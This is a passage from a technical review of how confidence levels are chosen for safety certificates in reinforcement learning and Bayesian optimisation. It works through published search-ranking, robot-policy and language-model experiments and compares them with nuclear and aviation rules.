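Few published experiments seem to vary the confidence level and measure the resulting reward. Experimenters usually fix δ and vary the amount of data, the training algorithm or the safety limit. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh fixed δ at 5 percent in their 2015 policy-improvement experiments, Chittepu and colleagues fixed it at 10 percent for language models, and Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) fixed it at one in ten million in *SPoRt*. Comparing results across these papers doesn't isolate the effect of δ, because the tasks and bounds also differ. Readers can, however, use a published failure count to calculate what the same data would have certified at another confidence level, and one experiment, on search rankings, varies δ directly.

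### Search rankings learned from clicks

Gupta and colleagues train a new search ranker on clicks logged under the existing one. Each search is an episode with a single decision, the order of the results, and the return is the number of clicks. The method picks the ranker with the highest estimated return after subtracting a penalty, which comes from Cantelli's inequality:

√( Z · d₂ · (1 − δ) / (δ · N) )

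N is the number of logged searches. Z is the average number of results a user looks at, about 1.46 in the experiments. d₂ measures how differently the two rankers spread users' attention over the documents, and equals 1 when they spread it identically. The existing ranker is the fallback policy.

The experiments use three public collections of search queries, with documents that people have graded for relevance. Gupta and colleagues trained the existing ranker on 3 percent of the grades and simulated the clicks. A simulated user looks at the result in position k with probability 1/k², and clicks on it with a probability that ranges from 0.2 for an irrelevant document to 0.3 for the most relevant. The new rankers learned from 100 to a billion logged searches. They are scored by NDCG, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top.

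Gupta and colleagues then lowered δ from 0.1 to 0.00001, raising the confidence level from 90 to 99.999 percent. At 0.1, the results were very close to those without a penalty. As δ fell, performance moved towards that of the existing ranker. Between 0.0001 and 0.00001 it hardly changed, although the penalty more than tripled.

Performance stops changing because the certification loss has a cap. A heavy enough penalty makes the method keep the existing ranker, and no penalty can push it further than that. The most it can lose is the gap between the best ranker it could have learned and the existing one:

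| Data set | Existing ranker | Ranker learned from a billion searches | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Webscope | 0.677 | 0.730 | 0.053 (7%) |
| MSLR-WEB30k | 0.435 | 0.480 | 0.045 (9%) |
| Istella | 0.635 | 0.706 | 0.071 (10%) |

These caps are low because the existing ranker was already decent. With a poor fallback, the same δ could lose far more.

With little data, the extra caution increases reward. After 400 logged searches, the ranker trained without a penalty scored 0.659, 0.389 and 0.576 on the three data sets, all below the existing ranker's scores. The ranker trained with the penalty matched the existing ranker to within 0.001. Without the penalty, the new ranker needed between 1,100 and 11,000 searches to catch up with the existing one, compared with between 125 and 400 with the penalty.

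A small δ should therefore reduce reward the most at intermediate amounts of data. With 10,000 logged searches, the penalty for a new ranker with a d₂ of 1.5 exceeds the existing ranker's by 0.008 clicks per search at δ = 0.1 and by 0.86 at δ = 0.00001. Better documents can add at most about 0.15 clicks per search, so the larger penalty rules out the new ranker however good it is. With a billion searches, the difference at δ = 0.00001 shrinks to 0.003 and hardly matters. Because δ and N enter the formula almost only as a product, lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.00001 requires about 11,000 times as many searches to keep the penalty the same.

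That predicts a long delay before a very cautious ranker starts to improve, but Gupta and colleagues report no downside to setting δ at 0.00001. They plot this comparison without a table of scores, so it is hard to say how large a loss in the middle range would need to be to be noticeable. Their conclusion that a low δ needs no tuning is safe at the two ends of the range but less certain in between.

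The cap fails with an older version of the penalty, which compares the exact rankings the rankers produce instead of how they spread attention. Performance with this penalty got considerably worse as δ fell. In the main comparison, after 400 searches, the new ranker scored 0.449 on the Istella data, against 0.635 for the existing ranker. Gupta and colleagues think this happened because the training program had no access to the existing ranker and had to estimate its behaviour from the log. So many rankings are possible that this estimate is poor, and a heavier penalty pushed the new ranker towards copying whichever rankings happened to be in the log. The cap applies only if more caution moves the new policy towards the real fallback. A held-out safety test avoids the problem because its fallback is the old policy itself.

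The experiment measures how δ affects reward, but ten runs per setting are too few to measure how often the guarantee fails. Gupta (2025) includes the same study in a doctoral thesis, *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, and adds that the guarantee depends on a model of how users click. If real users behave differently, the guarantee doesn't hold at any δ. A later chapter proposes a method that doesn't rely on such a model.

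### Twelve robot policies at three confidence levels

Unlike a ranker, which can move gradually towards its fallback, a finished policy either passes its test or fails. GS and colleagues tested policies in three simulated robot tasks: SafetyAnt, with a four-legged walker, and SafetyCar and SafetyPointGoal, in which a car and a point-shaped robot, respectively, have to reach goals. They trained one policy per task with each of four algorithms. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore safety, while PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a penalty for safety costs that adjusts during training. Each of the 12 policies ran for 10,000 episodes without added noise. An episode counted as a failure if the robot didn't complete its task or its safety cost exceeded 100, and the failure tolerance was 5 percent.

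GS and colleagues required 90 percent confidence across all nine noise settings in the grid for each policy. They used the union bound to set the confidence level for each test at 98.9 percent, and two of the 12 policies passed at that level.

Nine of the others were hopeless. They failed in between 7.75 and 99.9 percent of their episodes, so no confidence level anyone would use could certify them at a 5 percent tolerance. That leaves the three TRPO-Lagrangian policies. The following Clopper-Pearson bounds are for one test of one policy. They are not in the paper, but follow from its failure rates:

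| Task | Failures in 10,000 episodes | Upper bound at 95% | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnt | 81 | 0.97% | 1.04% | 1.13% |
| SafetyPointGoal | 287 | 3.16% | 3.28% | 3.42% |
| SafetyCar | 460 | 4.96% | 5.11% | 5.28% |

The SafetyAnt and SafetyPointGoal policies pass at all three confidence levels, and would still pass with a δ of one in a billion. On those two tasks the operator deploys the same policy at 95 and at 99.9 percent, and loses no reward by requiring more confidence. The SafetyCar policy passes at 95 percent and fails at 99, with the switch at about 96.6 percent. The other three SafetyCar policies are far over the tolerance, so the task then has no certified policy. The operator gives up the failed policy's average return of 23.35 and gets whatever the fallback earns.

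This certificate at 95 percent assumes that the operator chose the TRPO-Lagrangian policy before seeing any test results. An operator who tested all four SafetyCar policies and deployed whichever passed would have to divide δ by four, and the policy would then fail at 95 percent too.

Changing the tolerance has a much larger effect. The next table gives the number of policies, out of 12, that pass a single test:

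| Failure tolerance | Pass at 95% | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the confidence level removes at most one policy at any tolerance in the table. Tightening the tolerance from 10 to 1 percent removes three policies at 95 percent confidence and all four at 99.9 percent.

The definition of failure affects the bounds at least as much as the confidence level does. GS and colleagues reran their analysis of the TRPO-Lagrangian policies with other limits on the safety cost per episode. In SafetyAnt with small adversarial disturbances, lowering the limit from 100 to 50 raised the average upper bound on the failure rate across nine settings from 3.2 to 37.6 percent. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 percent changes the bounds in the first table by about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

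Reward also depends more on the safety limit than on δ. In SafetyPointGoal with slight noise in the actions, the TRPO policy averaged a return of 27.0 but failed in 12 percent of episodes. The certified TRPO-Lagrangian policy averaged 21.7, about 20 percent less. This loss comes from the safety limit and is the same at every confidence level in the table.

### How much of the SafetyCar result is luck

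The SafetyCar policy's failure rate is so close to the tolerance that another 10,000 episodes could have reversed the verdict. The appendices of GS and colleagues contain two more batches under what should be the same conditions. One comes from a study of changes in mass and friction, with both at their normal values, and the other from a study of randomised physics, with the randomisation at zero. The three batches had 460, 481 and 459 failures. A 95 percent test of 10,000 episodes allows 463, so the policy passes twice and fails once. The same random variation produces odd results elsewhere in the paper, such as the policy passing with Gaussian noise in its actions and failing without it.

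Pooling the batches gives a failure rate of about 4.7 percent. If this is the true rate, the policy is safe, and the chance that it passes a test is:

| Test episodes | At 95% | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 43% | 20% | 6% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 64% | 34% |

For a policy this close to the limit, raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 percent with 10,000 episodes reduces the chance of certification from about one half to almost zero. Tripling the data at 99.9 percent restores most of that chance, which agrees with the normal approximation, under which restoring all of it takes about 3.5 times as much data.

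GS and colleagues suggest collecting the data in stages and running more episodes only when early results look promising. This would save a lot of simulation on the nine policies that have no realistic chance of passing. It is risky for the SafetyCar policy, because extending a test until the policy passes raises the error probability above δ.

A more cautious variant of the policy would be a better remedy. In their appendices, GS and colleagues also ran the SafetyCar policy with a delay between its decisions and its actions. With a delay of two time steps, it failed in about 4.2 percent of episodes, averaged over three noise settings, and its return without noise fell from 23.35 to 21.90. If an operator deliberately added this delay, the policy would pass a fresh test of 10,000 episodes at 99.9 percent confidence about three times in four, compared with 6 percent of the time for the original.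 The operator would lose 6 percent of the return instead of all the gain over the fallback. It is surprising that slower reactions make the robot safer, and nobody has checked why they do here. The example shows how much the loss depends on whether the operator has a slightly safer policy available when the preferred one fails the test.

GS and colleagues trained each of these 12 policies with a single random seed, and another run of the same algorithm could produce a policy on the other side of the tolerance. The results therefore don't show the typical loss for TRPO-Lagrangian or for any of the tasks.

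### A certificate that fails at any confidence level

GS and colleagues also certify the average return, using Hoeffding's inequality. For this certificate, δ makes no practical difference in two of the three tasks. With 10,000 episodes and 98.9 percent confidence per test, their margin of 300 in every task means they allowed an episode's return to vary over a range of 20,000.

In SafetyPointGoal, the four policies average a reward between 11 and 27 under mild action noise, but their certified minimums are between −273 and −289. The margin between the average and the certified minimum would be 245 at 95 percent confidence, 303 at 99 percent and 372 at 99.9 percent. Even at 50 percent confidence it would be 118, so none of these certificates rules out a reward of zero.

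GS and colleagues would need an unrealistic number of episodes to get the margin down to a tenth of the TRPO-Lagrangian policy's return, about 127 million at 95 percent confidence and 293 million at 99.9 percent. The obvious alternative is to use a narrower range for the return. If they could show that the return in this task always lies within a range of 60, for example, their existing 10,000 episodes would give a margin of 0.7 at 95 percent and 1.1 at 99.9 percent.

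In SafetyAnt the same margin is small relative to the TRPO-Lagrangian policy's average return of 2,863. The certified minimum would fall from 2,619 at 95 percent confidence to 2,492 at 99.9 percent, a drop of about 4 percent of the average return. The robot earns the same reward in both cases, so an operator is worse off at the higher confidence level only if they require a minimum return between those two values.

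### How far a certified policy may move from a safe one

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate avoid testing the new policy before it runs. They start from a base policy with a known failure rate and limit how much the new policy may differ from it. In any state, the new policy may choose an action with at most α times the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the base policy gives it.

Each step can therefore make any particular course of events at most α times as likely. After T steps, it is at most α^T times as likely. This holds for every course of events that ends in failure, so it holds for their total probability as well:

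failure rate of the new policy ≤ (bound for the base policy) × α^T

The experiment used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. Cloete and colleagues ran the base policy for about 10,000 episodes and calculated an upper bound of 0.9 percent on its failure rate, at 99.99999 percent confidence. They then trained a new policy to reach the goal faster. Whenever the new policy's behaviour broke the α limit, an optimisation step replaced it with the closest behaviour within the limit.

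With a tolerance of 10 percent and at most 21 steps per episode, α can be about 1.12. The average successful episode then took 13.7 steps instead of 14.0, only 2.1 percent shorter, although the permitted failure rate was more than ten times higher.

Little of this disappointing result comes from the extreme confidence level. A bound of 0.9 percent at that level implies roughly 45 failures in the 10,000 episodes. The same record would give a bound of about 0.58 percent at 95 percent confidence and 0.70 percent at 99.9. The largest permitted α would then be:

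| Failure tolerance | At 95% | At 99.9% | At 99.99999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.145 | 1.135 | 1.121 |
| 5% | 1.108 | 1.098 | 1.085 |
| 1% | 1.026 | 1.017 | 1.005 |

If the gain in speed is proportional to α − 1 over this small range, 95 percent confidence would have shortened episodes by about 2.5 percent instead of 2.1. Cutting δ from one in twenty to one in ten million would therefore give up a reduction of around 0.4 percent of the episode length. The confidence level matters more in the last row, where the tolerance is 1 percent. The base policy alone uses most of that allowance, so a slightly higher bound removes most of what is left.

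Episode length has a much stronger effect, since T is an exponent. Cloete and colleagues trained the base policy with a limit of 100 steps, but reduced it to 21 for the certificate after noticing that a typical episode took about 14. With 100 steps and a tolerance of 10 percent, α could be only 1.024 at their confidence level, and lowering the confidence to 95 percent would raise it to only 1.029. They also made the robot choose actions a tenth as often as the simulator's default, to keep the number of steps low.

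Most of the lost speed comes from the looseness of the bound, which reaches 100 percent and becomes useless at an α of about 1.25. Cloete and colleagues tried values up to 100 anyway and tested each resulting policy for 1,000 episodes. At α = 100, the policy trained under the limit took 12.0 steps on average, 14.3 percent fewer than the base policy, and the tests still bounded its failure rate at about 2.5 percent. This policy is well within the 10 percent tolerance and saves 2.0 steps, but the certificate issued in advance allows a saving of only 0.3. The confidence level accounts for about 0.05 of the 1.7 steps lost.

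The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method. Someone had to run the faster policy 1,000 times without a certificate to learn that it was safe, which an operator might not be able to allow in a real application. A policy that Cloete and colleagues trained without regard for the hazard was faster still at α = 100, with 11.3 steps, but it failed far more often. An operator who relied on experience with the first policy would have had no warning of this.

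### Changing the bound instead of the confidence level

Using a loose bound also lost far more reward than requiring high confidence did in the 2015 experiments by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh. They kept the confidence level at 95 percent and compared three safety tests computed from reweighted old episodes: the exact clipped bound, the t-test and the bootstrap. Depending on the test, the algorithm needed about 50 or about 900 logged episodes before it could improve on the existing policy. Until then, it returned the fallback.

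The least conservative bound therefore needed one-eighteenth as much data as the most conservative one. If 50 and 900 episodes were only just enough, keeping the same margins at 99.9 percent confidence would take about 175 episodes with the t-test and about 1,900 with the exact bound. An operator using the approximate t-test at 99.9 percent would still start improving much earlier than one using the exact bound at 95 percent.

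Approximate tests are least reliable in the far tail, but they caused no visible problems in these experiments. At a nominal confidence level of 95 percent, the algorithm approved a bad policy in fewer than 0.6 percent of trials, although δ allowed 5 percent.

The error rate was probably low partly because few candidates lay just over the limit, where most errors occur. It therefore depends on those tasks and candidates as much as on the tests. An operator who lowered the nominal confidence because of this low rate would be assuming that the next search will also produce few borderline candidates.

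### Checking whether the stated confidence is real

Experiments like these can confirm a 95 percent guarantee with a moderate number of trials, but the number needed grows quickly at higher confidence levels. Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with δ set to 10 percent, and their method never returned a language model that broke the harmfulness limit.

By the zero-failure rule, 30 trials without an error show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 9.5 percent, which is just enough to support the claim of 10 percent. They provide almost no evidence about higher confidence levels. A method with a true error rate of 5 percent would get through 30 trials without an error about one time in five.

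Confirming a δ of 0.1 percent in the same way takes about 3,000 clean trials. Each trial requires drawing a new data set and running the whole procedure on it, which for a language model includes training. Researchers who claim 99.9 percent confidence for large models will therefore have to rely for some time on the mathematics behind the test, including its approximations.

Checking the safety test alone takes much less compute than running full trials. A researcher can take one model whose harmfulness is known, or set the limit so that the model lies exactly on it, and draw thousands of test sets from a large pool of recorded scores. Each draw requires only arithmetic. Because a policy on the limit is the hardest case for the test, 3,000 draws would be more informative about δ than 3,000 full trials in which most candidates are well within the limit. The pool must be much larger than each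 test set and include the rare, very harmful responses that cause approximate tests to fail.

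## How confidence levels are chosen in published work and in industry

Chittepu and colleagues could support their guarantee with 30 trials because they set δ, the allowed probability that the guarantee is wrong, at 10 percent. Cloete and colleagues set δ at one in ten million. The stakes don't explain the difference, since the looser limit applies to language models that must avoid harmful answers and the stricter one to a simulated robot that must avoid a hazard. Published values of δ seem to depend more on the conventions of a research community and the difficulty of collecting more samples than on the damage a mistake would do.

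### Levels in research papers

The method in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) replaces a search ranker or text classifier only when the lower confidence bound on the replacement's reward exceeds the upper bound on the current system's reward. Each bound may fail with a probability of 5 percent, so by the union bound the guarantee holds at 90 percent confidence. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) covers policies that have a memory. Its method samples memory states that the policy could plausibly reach and estimates the share from which the policy would take an unwanted action, such as moving into an obstacle.

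| Work | δ | Limit or precision | Data | Reason given for δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues (2015) | 5% | at least the old policy's return | 50 to 900 logged episodes before the first improvement | the user may choose any value |
| Jagerman and colleagues | 5% per bound, 10% in total | no worse than the policy in use | up to a million rounds | none |
| Chittepu and colleagues | 10% | average harm score of at most 0 | 1,000 training prompts | none |
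| GS and colleagues | 10% across nine noise settings | failure rate of at most 5% | 10,000 episodes per setting | none |
| Marzari and Marchesini, experiments | 1% | estimate within 1.0 to 4.7 percentage points | 10,890 to 127,359 memory states | none |
| Marzari and Marchesini, worked example | 0.1% | estimate within 5 percentage points | two samples of about 10,400 | the computation takes negligible time |
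| Cloete and colleagues | 0.00001% | measured bound of 0.9% on the failure rate | about 10,000 episodes | reference to a textbook |

Of the five papers after the first row, only the one by Cloete and colleagues justifies the confidence level used in its experiments, by citing the textbook on the scenario approach. None of the five takes the consequences of a false certificate into account.

Marzari and Marchesini's worked example comes closest to justifying a choice of confidence level. Their method needs about 5,500 samples of each kind at 95 percent confidence and 10,400 at 99.9 percent, and a graphics processor checks either number in a fraction of a second. When checking is that fast, there is little reason to accept lower confidence. In their largest run on the smallest grid, the margin of error was 1.0 percentage points at 99 percent confidence, and would have been 0.9 at 95 percent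 and 1.2 at 99.9 percent.

The stated δ can also be a poor guide to how cautious a method is. Chittepu and colleagues train each language model against a harm limit tightened by two terms, one for the training batch and one for the later safety test. They multiply these terms by 4 and 2 because those values balanced safety and helpfulness well in their experiments. At 90 percent confidence, the term for the safety test alone pushes the model 2.56 standard errors below the limit, which is the distance that a 99.5 percent test would require. The multipliers are therefore a large part of the reason for the clean record over 30 trials. Lowering δ to 0.1 percent would make the tightening during training 2.4 times as large unless someone retuned the multipliers. The safety test itself would barely change. With the 4,000 held-out prompts of their second experiment, its margin would grow by only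 0.03 standard deviations of the harm score.

The 90 percent confidence level used by Jagerman and colleagues has the opposite problem. It applies to each round separately, but their algorithm checks the bounds at every round, up to a million times. A union bound over a million checks would make the main term of the margin 2.2 times as wide. The algorithm also trains and tests the new policy on the same data, which the held-out safety test is meant to prevent. Even so, they never saw the algorithm deploy a worse policy, and they conclude that the bound is loose.

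Jagerman and colleagues also ran a version with no confidence bounds, which deploys a policy as soon as its estimated reward is higher than the current policy's. It was never unsafe in their experiments either. On three text-classification tasks with clean feedback, its gain in reward over the starting policy was 21 to 79 percent larger than the cautious version's during the first 10,000 rounds, but only 1 to 14 percent larger over a million, so the bounds mostly delayed the improvement. With very noisy clicks, however, the cautious version never deployed a new ranker on two of three search data sets, and so missed the whole improvement. Jagerman and colleagues note that a lower δ reduces exploration, but they don't measure by how much.

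### Letting the user choose

Some companies leave the choice to the customer. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes systems that Adobe built to pick offers on bank websites. The user sets both the confidence level and the lowest acceptable performance. The software draws a "risk plot", a curve of the lower bound on a policy's performance at many confidence levels. The paper's curves were computed from visits in which the bank had shown random offers, about 20,000 at one bank and 250,000 at another. A manager can see from the curve how much guaranteed performance falls as the confidence level rises, which a single pass-or-fail test at 95 percent would not show.

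The curve is risky if the manager looks at it before choosing a confidence level. The SafetyCar policy of GS and colleagues, for example, passes a single test at every level up to about 96.6 percent, so a manager could choose 95 percent in order to deploy it or 99 percent in order to reject it. If the manager always picks the highest level at which the policy passes, nearly any policy with a good measured result gets a certificate, and δ no longer limits the probability of certifying an unsafe policy. Cloete and colleagues collect their episodes before they choose a confidence level, which is harmless as long as the outcomes don't influence the choice.

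The confidence level a company needs also depends on how often it updates its policy. Suppose a bank tests a new offer policy every month at 95 percent confidence, and each candidate is just bad enough that it should fail. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one bad policy passes in a year is 46 percent. To keep that probability below 5 percent, the bank needs 99.6 percent confidence in each test, which widens Hoeffding's margin by 35 percent. A bank that updates once a year can get the same protection from a 95 percent test.

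### Constants in safe Bayesian optimisation

Engineers who tune a robot or controller on real hardware often use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and uses it to pick the next one. In the safe version, popularised by the SafeOpt algorithm, the model gives each untried setting a predicted performance μ and an uncertainty σ. The algorithm only tries settings for which μ − β·σ is above a safety threshold. The multiplier β has the same role as t in the safety test.

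For a guarantee with probability 1 − δ, this bound has to be right for every setting and at every step at once. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, discuss several formulas for β that achieve this. In a simple case, one of them becomes

β = B + (R/√v) · √( D + 2·ln(1/δ) )

B is an upper limit on a norm of the unknown performance function and roughly measures how large and wiggly the function can be. R is the scale of the measurement noise, v is the noise variance that the model assumes, and D grows as the algorithm collects informative data. With invented values of B = 2, R = √v and D = 10, β is 6.0 at 95 percent confidence and 6.9 at 99.9 percent. As with the union bound, the other terms make β less sensitive to δ.

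As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of a SafeOpt-type algorithm replaced such a formula with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), a robotics paper, illustrates its algorithm with an interval of two standard deviations.

A multiplier of 2 gives 97.7 percent confidence and a multiplier of 3 gives 99.9 percent, but only for a single setting and only if the model's assumptions hold. If an algorithm relied on 100 settings with independent errors, at least one bound would fail 90 percent of the time with a multiplier of 2, and 13 percent of the time with a multiplier of 3. In the invented example, the formula gives more than 5 even when δ is 1, so a multiplier of 2 doesn't correspond to any confidence level under that formula. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization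 and its ramifications for control* that with such constants "all theoretical safety guarantees are lost". In their simulations, the true function left the interval by a wide margin even in fairly easy cases.

Programmers took the shortcut because the older formulas are so conservative that the algorithm may never leave its starting point, and so gain no reward. Newer formulas are much tighter. Fiedler and colleagues report that the intervals they give are often only slightly wider than those from the usual rules of thumb, and that SafeOpt performed well and stayed safe when it used one of these formulas. So when B is known, an algorithm with a real guarantee loses little reward.

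B usually isn't known. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive it from what engineers normally know about a machine, and setting it too low led to many safety violations in their tests. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) similarly notes that the guarantee depends in practice on the choice of model, its calibration and the noise assumptions. In the example, lowering δ from 5 to 0.1 percent adds 0.9 to β, and so does raising the guess for B from 2 to 2.9, so an engineer who is unsure of B by that much gains little from debating the choice of δ.

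Their solution removes δ from the safety decision. It assumes the engineer knows the largest possible noise, E, and the fastest rate, L, at which performance can change as the setting changes. If a tried setting had a measured performance of y and the threshold is h, every setting within a distance of (y − E − h)/L of it is safe. With y = 1, h = 0, E = 0.1 and L = 3, for instance, the algorithm can move up to 0.3 units away. The multiplier β then affects only which safe setting the algorithm tries next, so engineers can tune it freely for reward. The method did better than other SafeOpt-type algorithms on synthetic functions. If L or E is wrong, though, there is no δ to bound the probability of an unsafe trial.

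### Nuclear and aviation rules

Older safety fields have official confidence levels. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, sets one in its rule for storing fresh reactor fuel. The rule limits k-effective, the ratio of neutrons produced to neutrons absorbed or lost, which is 1 when a chain reaction just sustains itself. If the storage racks could flood, the plant must calculate k-effective for that case and show that it doesn't exceed 0.95 "at a 95 percent probability, 95 percent confidence level". This 95/95 criterion, as engineers call it, corresponds to a failure tolerance p\* of 5 percent and a δ of 5 percent. Under the zero-failure rule, 59 runs without a failure satisfy it.

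These percentages are surprisingly lax for nuclear fuel, but most of the safety comes from conservative assumptions and a strict limit. Analysts have to assume that the racks are full of the most reactive fuel allowed and that the water contains no boron, which would absorb neutrons. The limit of 0.95 is also well below the value at which an accident could begin, so a plant that slightly exceeds it is still safe. Operators of learned policies could similarly set the cost limit d well below the level at which harm starts, though the stricter limit would reduce reward. A modest confidence level would then be enough, because most mistakenly certified policies would be just over the limit.

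Aviation regulators set a tolerated failure rate but no confidence level. A failure that would destroy an aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which US and European guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. By the zero-failure rule, showing this takes 3 billion flight hours without such a failure at 95 percent confidence and 6.9 billion at 99.9 percent. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need about 820 years to reach 95 percent and 1,890 years to reach 99.9 percent. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing therefore can't establish such a rate for software. Lowering the confidence level doesn't solve the problem, since even 50 percent takes 690 million hours.

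Manufacturers instead combine evidence about parts. Two independent systems that each fail once in 32,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Showing that one of them fails no more than once in 32,000 hours takes about 95,000 failure-free hours of testing at 95 percent confidence and 218,000 at 99.9 percent, which is feasible. But independence is hard to prove. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers separately write many versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two policies trained in the same simulator would probably share mistakes too. Regulators mostly judge software by evidence of how carefully the company developed and checked it.

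The guidance also sets stricter limits for failures with worse consequences. It allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one about once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one once in a billion.

### Choosing δ by its consequences

The same reasoning can set a confidence level. Let H be the harm, per episode and in the same units as the return, of running a policy that should have failed the test. In the worst case this happens with probability δ. Certification also costs about λ times the safety margin. With Hoeffding's margin for costs between 0 and 1, the total expected loss is

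δ·H + λ · √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

A smaller δ reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero shows that a given δ is the best choice when

H = λ / ( 2δ · √( 2n · ln(1/δ) ) )

The table uses the earlier example, with returns between 0 and 1, a shadow price λ of 2, and 1,000 test episodes.

| Confidence level | Reward lost to the margin | Harm H for which this level is best |
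|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.068 | 0.15 |
| 95% | 0.077 | 0.26 |
| 99% | 0.096 | 1.0 |
| 99.9% | 0.118 | 8.5 |
| 99.99999% | 0.180 | 56,000 |

A confidence level of 95 percent is right if a false certificate does harm equal to about a quarter of the largest possible return in every episode. For 99.9 percent, the harm must be about eight and a half times the largest return. If the harm is below about 7 percent of the largest return, the operator should skip the test. A one-off harm, such as the cost of a product recall, must first be divided by the number of episodes the policy will run.

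An operator who sets the confidence level too high loses much less than one who sets it too low. Using 99.9 percent when 95 percent would be best loses an extra 0.03 per episode, whereas using 95 percent when 99.9 percent would be best loses an extra 0.38, nearly all of it in expected harm.

The best confidence level also rises with the amount of data. A harm that justifies 95 percent confidence with 1,000 episodes justifies about 99.6 percent with 100,000, so a fixed convention of 95 percent becomes harder to defend as datasets grow. In tests for rare failures, where the margin shrinks like ln(1/δ)/n, the best choice is roughly δ = λ/(nH). For a harm of 1 and the values above, this gives a δ of 0.2 percent, compared with about 1 percent under Hoeffding's bound.

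The formula is pessimistic because it assumes every candidate is unsafe and exactly at the limit. If only one candidate in ten is unsafe, the harm has to be ten times as large to justify the same δ. H should be the harm of a typical mistaken certificate, and a policy that passes by mistake usually exceeds the limit by only a little. For the insulin clinic, this would be a minute or two more of low blood sugar a day rather than a death. Setting H to the worst imaginable outcome makes δ far too small.

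Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated the best error probability for drug trials by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a useful one, using data on the burden of different diseases. They found that the customary 2.5 percent was much too strict for pancreatic cancer, where the best value was around 25 percent because patients have so little to lose. It was too lax for prostate cancer, where the best value was below 2 percent.

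Every choice of δ implies a value for the harm H, although many people object that harm is too hard to quantify, especially when it involves injuries. A researcher who picks 95 percent confidence with the data in the table acts as if H were 0.26. The estimate of H doesn't have to be precise, because a tenfold error changes the best δ by roughly a factor of ten but the reward lost to the margin by only about 0.02.

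A fixed confidence level is harder to manipulate than one chosen from the estimated harm, H. A company that wants to deploy the SafetyCar policy could lower its estimate of H after the test until 96 percent confidence was enough. It has a motive to do so because it earns the reward while other people may suffer the harm. A regulator can keep most of the protection of a fixed convention by setting H, or a δ for each class of harm, before anyone runs the test, much as aviation guidance does for failure rates. Even with δ fixed at 5 percent, though, a company can change the definition of failure. In SafetyAnt, for example, halving the cost limit moved the failure bound far more than any common change in δ would.

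The calculation also leaves out the chance that the test's assumptions are wrong. If there is a 1 percent chance that the environment differs from the test data in a way that matters, the expected loss rises by 0.01·H at every confidence level, so the best δ stays the same. With H at 8.5, the increase is 0.085, ten times the expected harm from δ at 99.9 percent confidence. The operator would then do better to spend more on checking the assumptions than on raising the confidence level.

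### Guarantees without δ

In *Conformal Policy Control*, the user sets one number, α, the largest acceptable expected loss. This expectation averages over both the data and the next episode, so it already includes the chance that the data were misleading. An operator who only cares about average harm therefore doesn't need to set a separate confidence level.

The method starts with a safe policy, data logged from that policy, and an untested optimised policy. It caps how much more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the safe one. With a cap near zero, the agent behaves almost exactly like the safe policy, and with a very high cap it behaves like the optimised one. For each cap, the method reweights the logged losses to estimate the new policy's loss. It then raises the cap from the safe end and stops before the first value whose estimate, after a conservative adjustment,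 exceeds α. This order matters because the expected loss can rise and then fall as the cap increases, and a search from the other end might stop at a value that looks safe only by luck. During use, the agent rejects some sampled actions so that the rest obey the cap. Users can change α without retraining anything.

The reward this can save is easiest to see in the simplest conformal method, which involves no reweighting. It adds one imaginary episode with the worst possible loss to the recorded ones and requires the average loss to be at most α. With 1,000 episodes and α set to 5 percent, it permits 49 failures. The Clopper-Pearson test with the same limit permits 38 at 95 percent confidence and 29 at 99.9 percent. The conformal method's permitted failure rate is therefore 0.1 percentage points below the limit, compared with 1.2 and 2.1 for the two Clopper-Pearson tests, and its margin shrinks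 like 1/n, where n is the number of episodes.

The saving comes from a weaker guarantee, which limits only the average failure rate. With α at 5 percent, the simple method accepts a policy after 19 episodes without a failure. A policy that fails 10 percent of the time has about a 14 percent chance of passing. The average stays within the limit because the test usually rejects such a policy, but an operator with an unlucky data set may deploy one that fails twice as often as α suggests. An expected failure rate of 5 percent is compatible with a 50 percent chance that the deployed policy's true rate is 10 percent.

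A certificate that gives both p\* and δ also limits the average risk, since the next episode fails with a probability of at most p\* + δ. To keep that sum at 5 percent with as few clean episodes as possible, an operator should choose a δ of a little under 1 percent and a p\* of a little over 4 percent, which takes 113 episodes. Choosing 95 percent confidence would use up the whole 5 percent, so p\* would have to be zero. When nobody can quantify the harm, this gives a rule for δ: make it about a sixth of the total risk, or a tenth if the total is as low as 0.1 percent. The δ of one in ten million used by Cloete and colleagues adds practically nothing to a tolerance of 10 percent, and neither would one in ten thousand.

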